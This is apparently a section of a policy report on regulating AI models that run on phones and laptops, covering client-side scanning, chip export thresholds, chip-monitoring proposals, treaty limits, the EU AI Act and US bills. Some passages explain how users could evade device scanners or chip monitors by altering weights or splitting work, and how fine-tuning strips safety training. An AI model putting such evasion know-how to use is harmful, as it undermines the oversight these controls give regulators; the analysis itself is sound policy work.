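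In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, security researchers Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) set out the main objections to this kind of client-side scanning. The phone can't check whether an entry on the list is an abuse image or a protest poster, so a government could expand the search just by adding entries. Scanning would also search everyone's device without any suspicion of wrongdoing. And criminals can study the scanner on their own devices and learn how to avoid it.

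These problems would be worse for a local language model. Apple's scheme looked for copies of known images, but a new prompt or newly generated image would not be on a list. The phone would need a classifier to guess whether the content is harmful, which would make more mistakes than matching known images. The people of most concern could also avoid the scanner by running an open-weight model on a computer without it. Blocking harmful output inside a built-in model is easier to justify, because nobody else needs to learn what the user asked.

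### What export controls cover

Export controls restrict who can buy powerful chips abroad. The rules that the US Commerce Department introduced in October 2023 rate each chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = TOPS × bits per number

The calculation uses the number format that gives the highest result and doesn't count skipped multiplications by zero. A chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centers falls under these rules only if its result is 4,800 or above.

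| Chip | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phone NPU with 40 INT8 TOPS | 40 × 8 | 320 |
| Snapdragon X2 Elite laptop NPU | 80 × 8 | 640 |
| NVIDIA Jetson T5000 robot module | 1,035 × 4 | 4,140 |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 gaming GPU | 661 × 8 | 5,288 |
| NVIDIA H100 data-center GPU | about 2,000 × 8 | 16,000 |

The phone's NPU would have to be 15 times as fast to reach the limit. The rule also counts a chip's CPU and GPU, but even the 180 TOPS that Intel advertises for all of Panther Lake would give only 1,440, which is below the limit. Of the consumer products here, only the gaming GPU is fast enough to reach it.

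The formula is also a poor measure of how well a chip runs local language models, because it ignores memory. A desktop computer with 128 GB of shared memory may have a chip that scores far below the limit, yet it can hold a model several times as large as an RTX 4090 can with 24 GB.

Regulators are concentrating on data-center chips. Dille (2026) reports in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* that the department issued a rule in November 2026 to close a loophole in the controls on AI chips. The rule followed a scandal involving NVIDIA's co-founder Jensen Huang, and lawmakers are investigating whether the company's chips reached China.

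Governments can also control exports of models, but US export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. Khawam argues that such controls can work only at the right points, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. According to InternetUA, China proposed in October to ban exports of technology that uses AI to create malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws automatically.

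### Chips that report or limit their use

Some researchers want chips to help enforce rules. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that data-center chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could later check the snapshots against the developer's account of the training run. Shavit designed the system to leave consumer devices alone. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips, so it would not cover ordinary phones and laptops either.

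Extending such schemes to consumer chips would be difficult. A chip can count operations, but one can infer little about their purpose from the count, and Puri found that harmful campaigns needed fewer operations than ordinary tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 80 quadrillion operations to write the 100,000 political posts in the earlier example, and a 40-TOPS NPU could perform them in 33 minutes at full speed.

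A more detailed monitor would have to recognize which model is running, and users could disguise the model by changing its weights or splitting the work between the CPU and GPU. A remote off switch in every phone would also be an attractive target for hackers and hostile governments.

Devices already in use further weaken any new requirement. Suppose 3 billion capable devices are in use and makers sell 500 million a year with the new controls. Even if every sale replaced an old device, half of the old devices would still be in use after three years, and someone planning misuse needs only one. Old hardware also becomes more useful as models improve.

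### Treaty proposals

Proposals for an international AI treaty usually set a hardware threshold far above the computing power of a consumer device. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed. It would require countries to move AI chips into monitored facilities if the chips belonged to a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

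At about 2,000 INT8 TOPS per H100, the threshold is around 32,000 TOPS, or 800 phones with 40-TOPS NPUs. A household's phones and gaming computers would stay well below it. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) suggests a stricter limit of eight of the best GPUs from 2024, which would still permit an ordinary PC.

These limits are meant to stop the training of dangerous new models, not to police the use of small ones. But better methods could let people train or run dangerous models on hardware below the threshold, so the draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient AI algorithms. That restriction would slow the improvement of AI models that run on phones, even though nobody would have to register a phone.

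### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based and whether the model runs on a server or a phone. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless their model poses a systemic risk.

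Models that fit on phones will rarely reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, so the 8-billion-parameter version took around 1.7 × 10^24 operations (6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion), about a sixth of the threshold.

The EU AI Act largely does not cover people who remove a model's safety training. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 100 examples uses tens of millions of times less computation than that threshold.

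If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The developer of an open-weight model could take down the official download page, but private copies would keep working. The Act's bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, apply wherever the model runs. However, most of the Act's duties for users don't apply to personal, non-professional activity.

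### The bills before Congress

Congress has several proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main ones:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.
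- The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, the duties fell on large frontier developers, defined partly by computing power and revenue, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). They included protecting model weights from theft.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

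All three would let the government block dangerous models. That power would work before a model is published, but a ban on further releases wouldn't disable a copy already on someone's laptop.

Two of the SAFE AI Act's provisions could still matter after a model's release. Liability could make developers more careful about publishing weights, though courts would have to decide who is responsible when a user has altered the model. The draft's emergency powers are designed "to stop dangerous models", as its sponsor Sara Jacobs put it in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An emergency order could stop a cloud model within hours, but for an open-weight model it could at most stop the developer and large download sites from distributing more copies. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the other measures would take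 18 months to start, long enough for several generations of open models to appear.

A House bill from July has the same limitation. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that it would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. But a published model has no central switch for the government to use.

Other drafts deal with open weights more explicitly. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate bill from September 2025 that counts open-source release as deployment, so a developer could publish a covered model only while complying with federal evaluation. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball defines open-weight release, hosted inference and on-device distribution as separate ways to provide a model. This distinction is useful because Apple can update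 a model it distributes on its own phones, while the publisher of an open-weight model can't update every copy.

### The House report on Chinese models

The November 20, 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models focuses more on copies already in use. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the investigation covered the models' origins, their training and how companies acquire them. The chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products, whose buyers may never learn where the model came from.

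They compare the task to removing and replacing Huawei's network equipment, which cost Congress $5 billion. Finding models would be harder, because a technician can see a radio on a tower but can't tell where a renamed file came from.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the 12 recommendations. One is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Another would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A contractor would then have to find and replace any such models it had already downloaded, or risk losing business. The chairmen thus avoid having to recall a model by regulating the organizations that use it. An individual with the same model at home would be unaffected.

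The table compares how the main measures would treat a downloaded model.

| Measure | Main target | Copy already on a device |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | companies that offer models | keeps working; some uses are illegal |
| MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts | frontier developers | keeps working; the government could block new releases |
| House "kill switch" bill | risky models | no technical way to shut down an offline copy |
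| House chairmen's recommendations | contractors and critical infrastructure | those organizations would have to replace it |

Governments can also regulate possession. In February 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to possess AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images. Such a law applies to a copy on an offline laptop, though the police still have to find it. A possession ban is easier to justify for a tool built for one illegal purpose than for a general model that also has legal uses.

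### Positions on regulating local AI

Supporters of open models point to cost and independence. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance sees benefits across industries, including cheaper AI. Moonshot says open models let more organizations check their own software for flaws. The best argument may be that nobody can take a downloaded model away, which matters to a hospital or company that could lose a cloud service overnight. Some critics of Chinese models also want more American open-weight models. The House chairmen recommend an American open-weight program, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote US models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

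Those who see open models mainly as a security problem point to how quickly dangerous abilities spread. According to the chairmen, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's new model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report also describes break-ins at several South Korean financial institutions by an attacker who used a DeepSeek model and an open-source hacking tool. The break-ins are good evidence that open models can help attackers, but they don't show that a phone or laptop could have run the model. For consumer devices, the argument for restrictions is stronger if small models keep catching up.

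Privacy groups worry more about how controls are enforced. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in 2021 that even Apple's narrowly designed scanning system was a backdoor, because a later government could demand a wider search. A company's promise to limit its scanner doesn't remove this risk, since the same software can search for something else. The objection is much weaker against testing or filtering a model before release, because neither involves searching anyone's device.

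People who want strict limits, such as Scher and colleagues, think publishing weights is too dangerous to leave to each developer, because nobody can undo even one careless release. This is a strong reason to test powerful models before publication, but a weaker one to restrict the small models on today's phones, because models that people have already downloaded can do most of the same things. Banning new releases of these small models would reduce misuse only slightly and deprive everyone of the improvements.
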